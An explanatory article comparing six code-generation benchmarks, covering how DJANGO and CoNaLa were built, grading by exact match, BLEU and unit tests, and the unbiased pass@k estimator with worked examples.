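# Six benchmarks for generating code from natural language: DJANGO, CoNaLa, HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and CodeContests compared

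## What a code-generation benchmark is and how answers are graded

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description in a natural language such as English. For example, given the request "return the longest string in a list", a system writes a few lines of Python that do so. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and grammars. Most systems since about 2021 are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code to continue the text they are given. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish code generation, which turns prose into code, from code translation, which turns one programming language into another, and code summarisation, which turns code into prose.

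Researchers compare code-generation systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed rule for deciding whether an answer is accepted. Each task has a prompt, the text the system receives, and a reference solution, a program known to be correct. In one HumanEval task, the prompt is the first line of a Python function called `longest`, followed by a docstring, the description that programmers write inside a Python function. The docstring asks for the longest of several strings, or the first of the longest if there is a tie, and gives three examples.

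Many benchmarks are split into parts. A system may learn from the training part, and its developers may adjust settings using the validation part, but only the test part produces the score. MBPP, for instance, has 974 tasks, of which 374 are for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small, specialised set), 90 for validation, 500 for testing and 10 for use as worked examples in the prompt. HumanEval has no training part.

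The six benchmarks differ most visibly in how much code the system has to write. DJANGO requires the least, a single line of Python at a time. *Learning to Generate Pseudo-code from Source Code using Statistical Machine Translation* (Oda, Fudaba and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a set of code lines with English descriptions. CoNaLa, which grew out of *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018), requires a snippet, a short piece of code that answers a "how do I" question on a programming site. HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), has 164 handwritten tasks, each of which requires a complete Python function. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), also requires functions,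 and crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) gathered 10,000 problems from coding websites, most of which require a whole program that reads input and prints a result. CodeContests, from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), consists of programming-competition problems, whose solutions can run to hundreds of lines and must finish within a time limit.

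### Comparing the answer with a reference text

The oldest way to grade an answer is to compare its text with the reference solution. Exact match accepts the answer only if the two texts are identical. This takes little compute and is unambiguous, but it can reject correct answers, because programmers can write the same thing in many ways. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a study of turning line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs, gives the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`. The two lines behave identically when `b` is a true-or-false value, but exact match rejects either one if the reference uses the other.

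BLEU, a score that researchers borrowed from machine translation, gives partial credit. It rests on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or symbols. Let p1 be the share of single symbols in the answer that also occur in the reference, p2 the share of pairs, and so on up to pN, with N usually 4. An n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so an answer cannot gain by repeating itself. Precision of this kind would still favour very short answers, and BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. The whole score is

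BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(1/N)

and runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Oda and colleagues use the example line `if x % 5 == 0:`, with the description "if x is divisible by 5". (The sign % gives the remainder of a division.) The line has seven symbols, counting the colon. Suppose one system outputs `if not x % 5:`, which does the same for whole numbers because Python treats a remainder of 0 as false, and another outputs `if x % 5 != 0:`, which does the opposite.

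| Answer | Behaviour | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Brevity penalty | BLEU with N = 2 | BLEU with N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if not x % 5:` | same as reference | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0 |
| `if x % 5 != 0:` | opposite | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

For the correct answer with N = 2, the square root of 5/6 × 2/5 is 0.58, and the penalty for being one symbol short lowers it to 0.49. With N = 4 the score is zero because no run of four symbols matches. In practice researchers pool the counts over the whole test set so that one line without a match doesn't make the total score zero, but pooling doesn't change which of the two answers scores higher. The example was chosen to show a weakness of BLEU, but Chen and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in real model output.

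Later variants of BLEU are meant to correct its weaknesses. CodeBLEU also compares the two programs' grammatical structure and how data moves through them, and CrystalBLEU ignores n-grams that are common across unrelated programs. Text comparison is still used mainly because it requires only a reference. DJANGO has no tests, and a single `if` line cannot run on its own.

### Running the program

The alternative is to run the answer and check what it does, regardless of how its text looks. Researchers call this grading by functional correctness. It relies on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program must give. In MBPP, a unit test is a line of Python stating, for example, that the function `merge_sort` must turn the list 3, 1, 4, 9, 8 into 1, 3, 4, 8, 9. In CodeContests, it is a text that the program reads and another that it must print. An answer usually counts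 as correct only if it passes every test of its task. Some papers, including *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also report the average share of tests passed as a measure of partial success.

Chen and colleagues defend functional correctness on the grounds that working programmers judge code the same way. In test-driven development, programmers turn the requirements into tests before writing the program, and other teams normally run tests before they accept new code. Somebody has to write the tests, however, and running programs of unknown behaviour is risky because they may delete files or open network connections. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox, an isolated environment in which to run them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists maintainability, readability,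 security and efficiency among the qualities of good code that a functional correctness score leaves out.

It matters whether the system sees the tests used for grading; those it doesn't see are called hidden tests. Kulal and colleagues gave their system a few public tests, then checked its final program on both those and hidden tests. In CodeContests, the problem statement contains one or two examples, and grading uses about 200 further tests. In MBPP, the prompt contains the same three tests used for grading, so a function that only stored the three expected outputs would pass.

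Even hidden tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass, which is called a false positive. For example, one HumanEval task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and its docstring gives the answers for 6, 101, 11, 13441, 61, 4 and 1. A function that calls every odd number above 1 prime gets all seven right, but would fail a test with 2 or 9. Li and colleagues checked solved problems by hand and put the false positive rate at 4 to 60 per cent, depending on the benchmark. A false negative is a correct program that fails, typically because a test requires something the description never mentioned. Austin and colleagues found MBPP tasks where the reference function silently converted a decimal number to a whole one and the tests expected the whole number.

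### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, which in principle yields the same program every time. Under sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs on the same prompt can yield different programs.

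Temperature, written T, controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. Say the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.2 the likelier token's probability rises to 0.999, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.67. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why papers describe the greedy setting as temperature 0.

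### pass@k and its estimator

A system can produce many different programs for one task, and some may pass the task's tests while others fail. The standard measure is therefore pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a task, averaged over the tasks of the benchmark. If each sample passes independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

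Chen and colleagues credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues, who actually reported a different one, the "success rate at B". Their system proposed up to 100 candidates for each line of a program. It then tried combinations of these lines on the public tests, starting with the most probable, until a program passed or the budget of B trials ran out. Because the system searched in order of probability, its trials were not independent draws.

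Nobody knows p, so researchers must estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest way is to draw k programs per task and note whether any passes. That is correct on average but noisy, since each task contributes a bare yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs (200 in their paper, for k up to 100), count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

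where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator counts all groups of k programs that one could pick from the n samples. The numerator counts the groups made up entirely of failures. Their ratio is the share of groups without a single passing program, and 1 minus the ratio is the share with at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, no group can consist of failures alone and the estimate is 1.

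If n = 10 samples are generated and c = 3 pass, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of samples that pass. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

When 3 of 10 samples pass, the chance that five different programs drawn from the pool all fail is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Setting p to 0.3 and calculating 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives only about 0.83. This shortcut uses 7/10 five times, which puts the chance that all fail at 0.168, as though each program went back into the pool after its draw. The same failed program can then be drawn twice, so the five draws may include fewer than five different programs.

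Bias is an average error over many repetitions, so one example cannot show which formula is right, but we can work out the averages for a small case. Suppose the true p is 0.5 and n and k are both 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. In a quarter of experiments both samples fail, and both formulas give 0. In another quarter both samples pass, and both formulas give 1. In the remaining half exactly one sample passes. The estimator of Chen and colleagues then gives 1, because the only possible pair contains a passing program, while the shortcut gives 1 − 0.5^2 = 0.75. The estimator therefore averages 0.75, the true value, and the shortcut averages 0.625.

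In general, the k independent samples in any particular group all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio in the estimator is the share of groups in which all the samples fail, so its average over many experiments is also (1 − p)^k.

The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows relative to k. With 50 passing programs out of 200, the unbiased formula gives 0.948 for pass@10 and the shortcut gives 0.944. But Chen and colleagues found that a small gap remained even when n was more than five times k. A laboratory using the shortcut could therefore raise its score just by drawing more samples from the same model. The unbiased formula remains standard, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses it for this reason.

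*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that pass@k requires the n samples to be independent draws for the same prompt and n to be reasonably large compared with k. A small n makes the estimate unstable, while a lack of independence makes it meaningless. The paper mainly criticizes evaluators who break the independence condition by taking n to be the number of test cases run on one program, since those tests are not separate attempts at the task.

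A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the pass@k estimates for its tasks, and it can't be calculated from the overall pass@1 alone. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 0.5, whereas putting 0.5 into the formula for a single task would give 0.97 for pass@5. How much a model gains from extra attempts depends on how many tasks it solves only occasionally. For one HumanEval task, Chen and colleagues report that a single sample from their model Codex passes with a probability of 0.005. A hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 39 per cent.

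For one of their mid-sized models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A low temperature suits a single attempt because it keeps the sample close to the most probable program, but a hundred attempts benefit from variety, since one success is enough and near-copies of a failure add nothing. Li and colleagues, who drew up to a million samples per problem, saw the same tendency, although a wide range of temperatures gave them similar results. A published pass@k therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

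What a pass@k score means for a user depends on k. A pass@100 score assumes that somebody can pick the working program out of a hundred, which requires the tests. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from an editor usually has no such tests and looks at one program, so pass@1 is the closer measure. CodeContests uses an intermediate measure, n@k, in which a system may sample k programs but submit only n. For uses where every run has to work, pass^k measures the probability that all k attempts succeed. It falls as k rises. A system that solves a task nine times out of ten succeeds five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time.

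Rankings by pass@k can be unreliable when there are few samples. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ran 11 models 80 times each on four sets of competition mathematics problems and measured how many runs the rankings took to settle. On two of the sets, rankings by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 often never settled. On the other two, they took about 70 and 49 runs, compared with 44 and 27 for the paper's own method, which estimates each model's underlying success rate with a range of uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favours that method, because the ranking treated as true was itself based on average success over all 80 runs. The sets were also much smaller than most code benchmarks, but the paper's advice not to declare a winner while two models' ranges overlap still applies. On HumanEval, one task is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so a lead of one point in pass@1 amounts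 to fewer than two tasks.

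## DJANGO: describing and writing single lines of Python

DJANGO is a collection of 18,805 lines of Python, each paired with pseudo-code, which here means a plain English description of the line. The lines come from Django, an open-source framework for building websites. Oda and colleagues hired one engineer, who had no other part in their research, to write the descriptions. They split the pairs into 16,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,805 for testing. The code is in Python 2 (*Antecedent Predictions Are More Important Than You Think*, 2022), which Python's developers have since retired.

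Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, and Yin and Neubig (2017), in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, print pairs such as these:

| Line of Python | Engineer's description |
|---|---|
| `timeout = int(timeout)` | convert timeout into an integer |
| `for p in parts[1:]:` | for every p in parts without the first element |
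| `if isinstance(elt, (Choice, NonCapture)):` | if elt is an instance of Choice or NonCapture classes |

Python counts list positions from 0, so `parts[1:]` means everything in `parts` from the second element on. The average line has 41 characters.

### The original task: explaining code to beginners

Textbooks often use pseudo-code because beginners can read it more easily than an unfamiliar programming language, but real programs rarely include any because experienced programmers don't need it. Oda and colleagues therefore trained translation software to turn code into English pseudo-code.

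They compared two kinds of translation software. Phrase-based translation learns which short runs of symbols correspond to which runs of words, then puts the words in order. For the line `if x % 5 == 0:`, it has to pair `% 5` with "by 5" and `== 0:` with "is divisible", then swap the two. The second pairing is wrong for most other lines, because comparing a value with zero usually has nothing to do with division. Tree-based translation starts from a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the line nest inside one another. It can learn a rule with gaps that turns `X % Y == 0` into "X is divisible by Y" for any X and Y.

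On the test lines, phrase-based translation scored 25.71 BLEU. The best tree-based version, which also used 20 handwritten rules to simplify the trees, scored 54.08. Both scores compare generated English with reference English, so they don't measure how well a system writes code.

Oda and colleagues also tested whether pseudo-code helps readers, but on a smaller Japanese dataset of solutions to arithmetic puzzles. Fourteen students rated functions as somewhat easier to understand with generated pseudo-code than without it (2.28 against 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 5). They also took nearly 30 per cent longer to read the functions with pseudo-code, which the researchers attributed to a few strange lines in the output.

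### From description to code

Ling and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, seem to have been the first to use DJANGO in the opposite direction, generating code from descriptions. They mainly wanted to generate the code for cards in two trading-card games, and added DJANGO to test whether their method worked elsewhere. They graded by exact match, with BLEU as a second measure. *Jointly Learning Semantic Parser and Natural Language Generator via Dual Information Maximization* (2019) later used the dataset in both directions.

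The system of Ling and colleagues writes code one character at a time, but at any point it can copy a whole word from the description instead. Copying matters because programmers choose names such as `elt` and `NonCapture` freely, and a system that picks from a fixed list of words can't produce a name it has never seen. The system reproduced 62.3 per cent of the test lines exactly with copying and 40.8 per cent without it.

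The same system got only 4.5 per cent of the cards right for Hearthstone, one of the games. A Hearthstone card takes about 350 characters of code, and its description doesn't include instructions for implementing the card's effect. Even phrase-based translation scored 31.5 per cent on DJANGO. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the parts of a description mostly coming in the same order as the parts of the line.

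### Building a syntax tree

A system that writes code as plain text has to learn Python's grammar from examples, and it can still leave out a bracket. Yin and Neubig, at Carnegie Mellon University, built the grammar into their 2017 system. It constructs a syntax tree step by step, with a neural network choosing among the options the grammar allows at each step. Ordinary software then converts the finished tree into Python.

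A year later, Yin and Neubig (2018), in *TRANX*, presented a more general version. TranX reads the grammar from a separate file, so the same system can also produce database queries or logical formulas. It has three kinds of action: applying a grammar rule, inserting a word, and ending a list. For the description "call the function cache.close", the steps would run as follows, with question marks for the gaps that remain:

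| Step | Action | Line so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the line an expression | `?` |
| 2 | Make the expression a function call | `?(?)` |
| 3 | Make the function part of an object | `?.?(?)` |
| 4 | Make the object a simple name | `?.?(?)` |
| 5 | Insert `cache` | `cache.?(?)` |
| 6 | Insert `close` | `cache.close(?)` |
| 7 | End the list of ordinary arguments | `cache.close(?)` |
| 8 | End the list of named arguments | `cache.close()` |

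The network never has to produce the dot or the brackets, because they follow from the rules it applied in steps 2 and 3. The probability of the whole tree is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which depends on the description and on the steps before it. For steps that insert a word, the network combines two routes:

p(word) = p(generate) × p(word | generate) + p(copy) × p(word | copy)

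Suppose the network gives copying a probability of 0.9 and generating from its vocabulary 0.1. If `cache` has a probability of 0.8 under copying and 0.1 under generating, its total probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Yin and Neubig also used trees because two pieces of code can be far apart in the text but adjacent in the tree, as a function's name and its last argument are. Their systems therefore pass information directly from each part of the tree to the parts below it. On DJANGO, this added only 0.1 of a percentage point in 2017 and one point in 2018, probably because the trees for single lines are small.

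Exact-match accuracy on the test lines rose as follows:

| System | How it writes code | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, 2016 | characters, with copying | 62.3 |
| Yin and Neubig, 2017 | syntax tree, with copying | 71.6 |
| Yin and Neubig, 2018 (TranX) | syntax tree, with copying | 73.7 |
| Beau and Crabbé, 2022 | plain code, with a pre-trained language model | 79.61 |
| Beau and Crabbé, 2022 | syntax tree, with a pre-trained language model | 79.77 |

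Yin and Neubig credited their 2017 gain of 9.3 points to the grammar, but their system also differed from Ling and colleagues' in other ways. Beau and Crabbé (2022), in *The impact of lexical and grammatical processing on generating code*, separated the effects by switching parts of a similar system on and off and training each version five times. In the simplest version, copying raised accuracy on the development lines from 26.9 to 62.9 per cent, and adding the grammar raised it only to 65.2. Once the system also had BERT, a language model pre-trained on English text, and standard placeholders for variable names, the grammar made no clear difference. Accuracy was 76.0 per cent without it and 75.3 with it, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

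So the grammar explains less of the progress than the sequence of scores suggests. Copying matters far more. Yin and Neubig found that removing it cut their 2017 system's score from 71.6 to 32.3 per cent. The grammar does provide valid syntax. Every line from Beau and Crabbé's best grammar-based system was valid Python, compared with an average of 92 per cent without the grammar.

The two highest scores came from systems without a grammar. Beau and Crabbé list 81.03 per cent for a 2021 system that also learned from a large amount of Python code that had no descriptions. In 2022, a model first trained to translate between human languages reached 81.83 per cent. The difference is about 14 of the 1,805 test lines, which is too few to establish which system is better.

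### How much the descriptions give away

Miceli Barone and Sennrich (2017) argue in *A Parallel Corpus of Python Functions and Documentation Strings* that DJANGO is unusually easy. Systems' BLEU scores on it were more than twice as high as those for translation between human languages, despite far less training data. Miceli Barone and Sennrich suspected that the pseudo-code was responsible, because it resembles the code so closely that a system can easily match the two.

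As an alternative, they collected about 150,000 Python functions from GitHub, along with the docstrings that the functions' programmers had written. An ordinary neural translation system scored 10.2 BLEU when it generated these functions from their docstrings. On DJANGO, a neural translation system that Yin and Neubig ran for comparison scored 63.4. But the two tasks differ in several ways, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much the pseudo-code alone contributes. The GitHub functions average 84 symbols, and a docstring often leaves out details that the code needs, so no system could reliably reproduce the reference code.

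Oda and colleagues noticed the high scores too. They pointed out that a line of code is easier to translate than an English sentence because it has only one possible grammatical structure. That may explain their own results, where the input was code, but it can't explain the 84.5 BLEU that Yin and Neubig's 2017 system scored in the other direction, from English to code.

Beau and Crabbé provide more direct evidence for the criticism. They found that over 26 per cent of the words in DJANGO's descriptions also appear in the code, and that the BLEU score between descriptions and code is 19.4 for DJANGO but only 0.32 for CoNaLa. A system that returned the English description unchanged would therefore score about 19 BLEU on DJANGO. Ling and colleagues got a similar score (18.6) from a simple program that finds the most similar description in the training data and returns its code, although the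 two papers may have split the text into symbols differently.

In one example pair, a system has to turn "for every p in parts without the first element" into `for p in parts[1:]:`. This requires copying two names and knowing Python's syntax for loops and for skipping an element. The system doesn't have to work out that the program needs a loop, why the first element should be left out, or what should happen to the others, because Django's programmers had made those decisions before the engineer described the line. A DJANGO score therefore measures knowledge of Python's syntax and accurate copying, but barely measures the ability to solve a programming problem.

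The mistakes made by Yin and Neubig's 2017 system fit this reading. For the same description, it wrote `for p in p[1:]:`, with the wrong name after `in`. Yin and Neubig examined 100 of the system's failures on DJANGO and attributed 30 per cent to copying errors of this kind. In another 25 per cent, the system implemented only part of the description, as when it checked whether `elt` belonged to `Choice` but not to `NonCapture`. Malformed English in the description accounted for 10 per cent.

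Only about 2 per cent of the failures were correct lines that exact match had rejected, such as `range(0, len(result))` where the reference had `range(len(result))`. Since the system failed on 28.4 per cent of the test lines, exact match understated its accuracy by roughly half a percentage point. This crude grading rule works fairly well because the descriptions follow the code closely and leave little room for a second correct answer.

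Some lines are still ambiguous without the surrounding program. One description begins "get translation_function attribute of the object t", which most programmers would write as `t.translation_function`. The reference code is `getattr(t, translation_function)`, where `translation_function` is a variable holding the attribute's name. The rest of the program would show which is meant, but the system is given only the description.

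### One engineer and one code base

One engineer wrote all the descriptions, so systems can also learn that person's habits. Several descriptions use "substitute" to mean storing a value. For example, "substitute the result for result" means storing a call's result in a variable named `result`. Another programmer might write "set result to" or "save it as result". Because the same engineer wrote the test descriptions, a high score doesn't show that a system can handle anyone else's wording.

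The code is similarly limited because it all comes from one project, although Django had many contributors and its style varies more than that of a one-person project. The program that returns the code of the most similar training description gets 14.7 per cent of the test lines exactly right, so at least that share of the test lines also occurs in the training data. Systems can get these lines right by memorising them, and the test doesn't measure how well they would do on a different project.

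### Use since 2022

DJANGO is still available in Hugging Face's *Django Dataset for Code Translation Tasks*, but the latest scores on it appear to date from 2022. Researchers have extended the idea of generating grammar rules to large language models. *Grammar-Based Code Representation* (2025) adds the rules to a model's vocabulary as extra tokens, so the model can produce a syntax tree the same way it produces text.

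Researchers have also built larger tasks from the code of the Django framework. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) introduces three benchmarks made from this code. In one, a model receives a source file with one method (a function that belongs to a class) missing, along with the method's first line and docstring, and has to write the whole method. The researchers insert the answer into the file and run the tests that Django's developers wrote for that method.

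## CoNaLa: short snippets from Stack Overflow

CoNaLa, the Code/Natural Language Challenge, contains 2,879 English requests paired with short Python snippets, both taken from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Two research groups at Carnegie Mellon University released it in 2018, with 2,379 pairs for training and 500 for testing. For example, given the request "sort list x in reverse order", a system should write `x.sort(reverse=True)`. Unlike DJANGO's descriptions, which follow existing code closely, a CoNaLa request states a goal, and the system has to select a function that achieves it.

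### Mining pairs from question pages

The title of a Stack Overflow question often describes what the asker wants to do, and the answers usually contain code. Matching titles to code is difficult because the code in an answer may also load a library, set up a sample list or show the program's output. Yin and colleagues labelled a sample of Python questions by hand and found that in nearly 70 per cent of cases the code matching the title was only part of a block. Earlier researchers had used whole blocks, typically from accepted answers that contained only one.

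Yin and colleagues start with "how to" questions, such as how to remove duplicates from a list. These made up about 36 per cent of the Python questions in their sample. Their software treats every run of consecutive lines in a code block as a candidate snippet, so a three-line block yields six candidates: each line alone, the first two, the last two, and all three. The software discards any candidate that isn't valid Python and pairs the rest with the question's title.

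Next, it calculates two groups of features, numbers that describe each pair. The structural features record whether the code fills a whole block, how many lines it has, whether it imports a library or begins by storing a value, and whether it comes from the accepted answer. They help to identify code that answers some question, but not to match it to the right question.

The correspondence features measure how well the code fits the title. They come from neural translation models, which Yin and colleagues trained on about 34,000 titles and code blocks paired by the older, cruder rule. If the title I consists of the words i1, i2, i3 and so on, its probability given the snippet S is

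P(I | S) = P(i1 | S) × P(i2 | S, i1) × P(i3 | S, i1, i2) × …

The probability of the code given the title, P(S | I), works the same way. Using both directions helps identify partial matches. If a candidate contains the right line plus several irrelevant ones, the title may still be easy to predict from the code, but the code is hard to predict from the title. The software therefore also records the lower of the two values. It also compares each candidate with the others on the same page.

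Finally, logistic regression turns the features into a probability that the code implements the title. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues set the weights using 527 Python pairs that one of them had labelled by hand. They used those pairs only to train and test the miner, and the benchmark's 2,879 pairs are separate.

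A randomly chosen candidate was correct only 10 per cent of the time for Python, and 6 per cent for Java. The full method found up to ten times as many pairs as the older rules with no loss of accuracy, but it needed both groups of features. With the structural features alone, the 100 top-ranked candidates were all whole blocks. The correspondence features tend to rank import lines highly, because `import datetime` fits a title about getting the current time even though it doesn't get the time. Some mistakes remained, such as ranking `list2.append(list1)` first for a question about adding the contents of one list to another. That code adds the whole list as a single item, and the original post had given it as an example of what not to do.

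### Rewriting the requests

The miner produced 598,237 pairs, each with an estimated probability of being correct, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CoNaLa* website. (NeuLab's *CoNaLa* page on Hugging Face lists slightly fewer, 593,891.) Professional programmers checked top-ranked pairs, and the researchers used the results to retrain the miner, according to the project's account of *CoNaLa*'s mining. Anyone may train on the mined pairs as long as they leave out the questions in the test set. The pairs vary in quality, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating External Knowledge through Pre-training for Natural Language to Code Generation*, judged only about the top 100,000 to be reasonably good.

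Even a correct pair can be unusable as a test. One mined pair combines the title "Sort a nested list by two elements" with `sorted(l, key=lambda x: (-int(x[1]), x[0]))`. This code sorts by the second element from high to low, then by the first from low to high, and it calls the list `l`. None of that is in the title, so a system could write a perfectly good answer that looks quite different. For the curated pairs, crowdworkers therefore rewrote the requests to include the names and values in the code:

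| Original title | Rewritten request | Reference code |
|---|---|---|
| copying one file's contents to another in python | copy the content of file 'file.txt' to file 'file2.txt' | `shutil.copy('file.txt', 'file2.txt')` |
| How do I check if all elements in a list are the same? | check if all elements in list `mylist` are the same | `len(set(mylist)) == 1` |
| Iterate through words of a file in Python | get a list of words `words` of a file 'myfile' | `words = open('myfile').read().split()` |

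In the first two rows, the rewriting mainly adds names. In the third, it also changes the task from going through the words of a file to making a list of them, to match the code.

Some rewritten requests still leave out essential information. Orlanski and Gittens (2021), in *Reading StackOverflow Encourages Cheating*, give the example "add a new axis to array a", for which the reference is `a[:, (np.newaxis)]`. The request doesn't specify that `a` is an array from NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, or where the new axis should go. The original question mentioned NumPy four times. When Orlanski and Gittens added the full text of the question to the input, the BLEU score of BART, a pre-trained language model, rose from 26.24 to 34.35. This task is easier than the official one, though, because about 88 per cent of the test questions contain code that a system can copy.

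### Scores from 2018 to 2021

CoNaLa's organisers grade answers with BLEU, which measures textual overlap with the reference on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores for both TranX systems come from Orlanski and Gittens, and the score for TAE comes from *MCoNaLa* (Wang, Cuenca and colleagues, 2022).

| System | Main features | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, 2018 | neural translation, curated pairs only | 10.58 |
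| Organisers' baseline, 2018 | the same, plus 100,000 mined pairs | 14.26 |
| TranX, 2018 | builds a syntax tree | 24.30 |
| TranX with reranking, 2019 | chooses among several candidate answers | 30.11 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | TranX with reranking, mined pairs and documentation | 32.26 |
| TAE, 2021 | general-purpose network with an extra training task | 33.41 |
| Orlanski and Gittens, 2021 | BART with mined pairs and the full question text | 35.32 |

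Xu and colleagues turned the documentation of Python's standard library, which pairs each function with a description, into about 13,000 training pairs. Adding these pairs directly lowered the score slightly, from 28.14 to 27.84 before reranking, because the documentation doesn't reflect what programmers ask about. It has 178 entries for `curses`, which controls text terminals, but only 17 for `json`, which handles JSON data and is used far more often. They then sampled the entries according to how often they resembled real Stack Overflow code, and the score rose to 30.69.

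Even this system often chose the wrong function. Asked to pick a random file from the C drive, it wrote `random.choice(os.path.expanduser('C:\\'))`, which picks a random character from the drive's name. The reference answer uses `os.listdir`, which lists the files. Across the test set, the extra training raised the accuracy of function calls only from 31.5 to 36.8 per cent.

### BLEU and correctness

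Suppose a system answers the request about `mylist` with `all(x == mylist[0] for x in mylist)`. This gives the same result as the reference for any non-empty list. For an empty list the two disagree, and it is unclear from the request which is right. The answer has 13 symbols, but only four count as matches: `mylist`, `==` and a pair of parentheses. One of its 12 pairs of neighbouring symbols matches, and no run of three does. Its BLEU score is therefore 16 with N = 2 and zero with the usual N = 4. But `len(set(mylist)) > 1`, which is true when the elements differ, scores 75 with N = 4.

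Real systems produce such cases too. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) quotes a baseline system's answer to a request to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c'. The system wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and has 'b' in place of 'c'. The answer still scored 48.09, well above the average of every system in the table.

Three of the later benchmarks have tests, which let researchers compare BLEU with correctness across many answers. Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's HumanEval programs and plotted those of right and wrong programs for four randomly chosen tasks. The distributions overlapped heavily, so no cut-off score could separate right from wrong. On MBPP, a task's average BLEU score correlated little with the share of programs that passed its tests.

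On APPS, BLEU scores were sometimes higher where models solved fewer problems. Hendrycks and colleagues compared each answer with every human solution to the same problem and kept the highest BLEU score. For GPT-Neo, the best model in their comparison, BLEU rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9 per cent to zero. The smallest GPT-2 model solved fewer problems than GPT-Neo but had higher BLEU scores on everything except the introductory problems. Nearly all of these programs were wrong, so the comparison provides little evidence about how correct answers score, but it does show that BLEU can rise for reasons unrelated to correctness.

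CoNaLa has no tests, so Evtikhiev and colleagues asked programmers to rate the answers instead. The scale ran from 0, for an irrelevant snippet, to 4, for one that solves the problem. Each answer received about 4.5 ratings on average, and the raters didn't know which system had written it. With the ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

| System | BLEU | Programmers' rating |
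|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.37 | 8.74 |
| TranX, curated pairs only | 28.58 | 26.69 |
| TranX, plus mined pairs | 31.48 | 35.22 |
| TranX, plus mined pairs and reranking | 33.14 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 59.85 |

Codex and the best TranX system are tied on BLEU, but the programmers rated Codex almost 20 points higher. TranX probably matched Codex on BLEU because it had trained on CoNaLa's pairs and picked up the style of the reference answers, while Codex saw only three examples in its prompt. Codex's training data may also have included Stack Overflow answers. Codex scored higher on ChrF, which compares runs of characters instead of whole symbols, with 42.84 against 32.67 for TranX.

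Five systems allow only ten comparisons, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created artificial systems by replacing 1 to 30 per cent of a system's answers with better-rated or worse-rated ones. They then compared pairs of systems whose BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant amount. The BLEU result did not match the programmers' ratings about 15 per cent of the time when the difference was 2 to 5 points, 12 per cent when it was 5 to 10 points, and less than 1 per cent when it was above 10. Evtikhiev and colleagues advise against trusting a difference of less than five points on any of the six text-based scores they tested, though their figures for BLEU suggest a threshold closer to ten.

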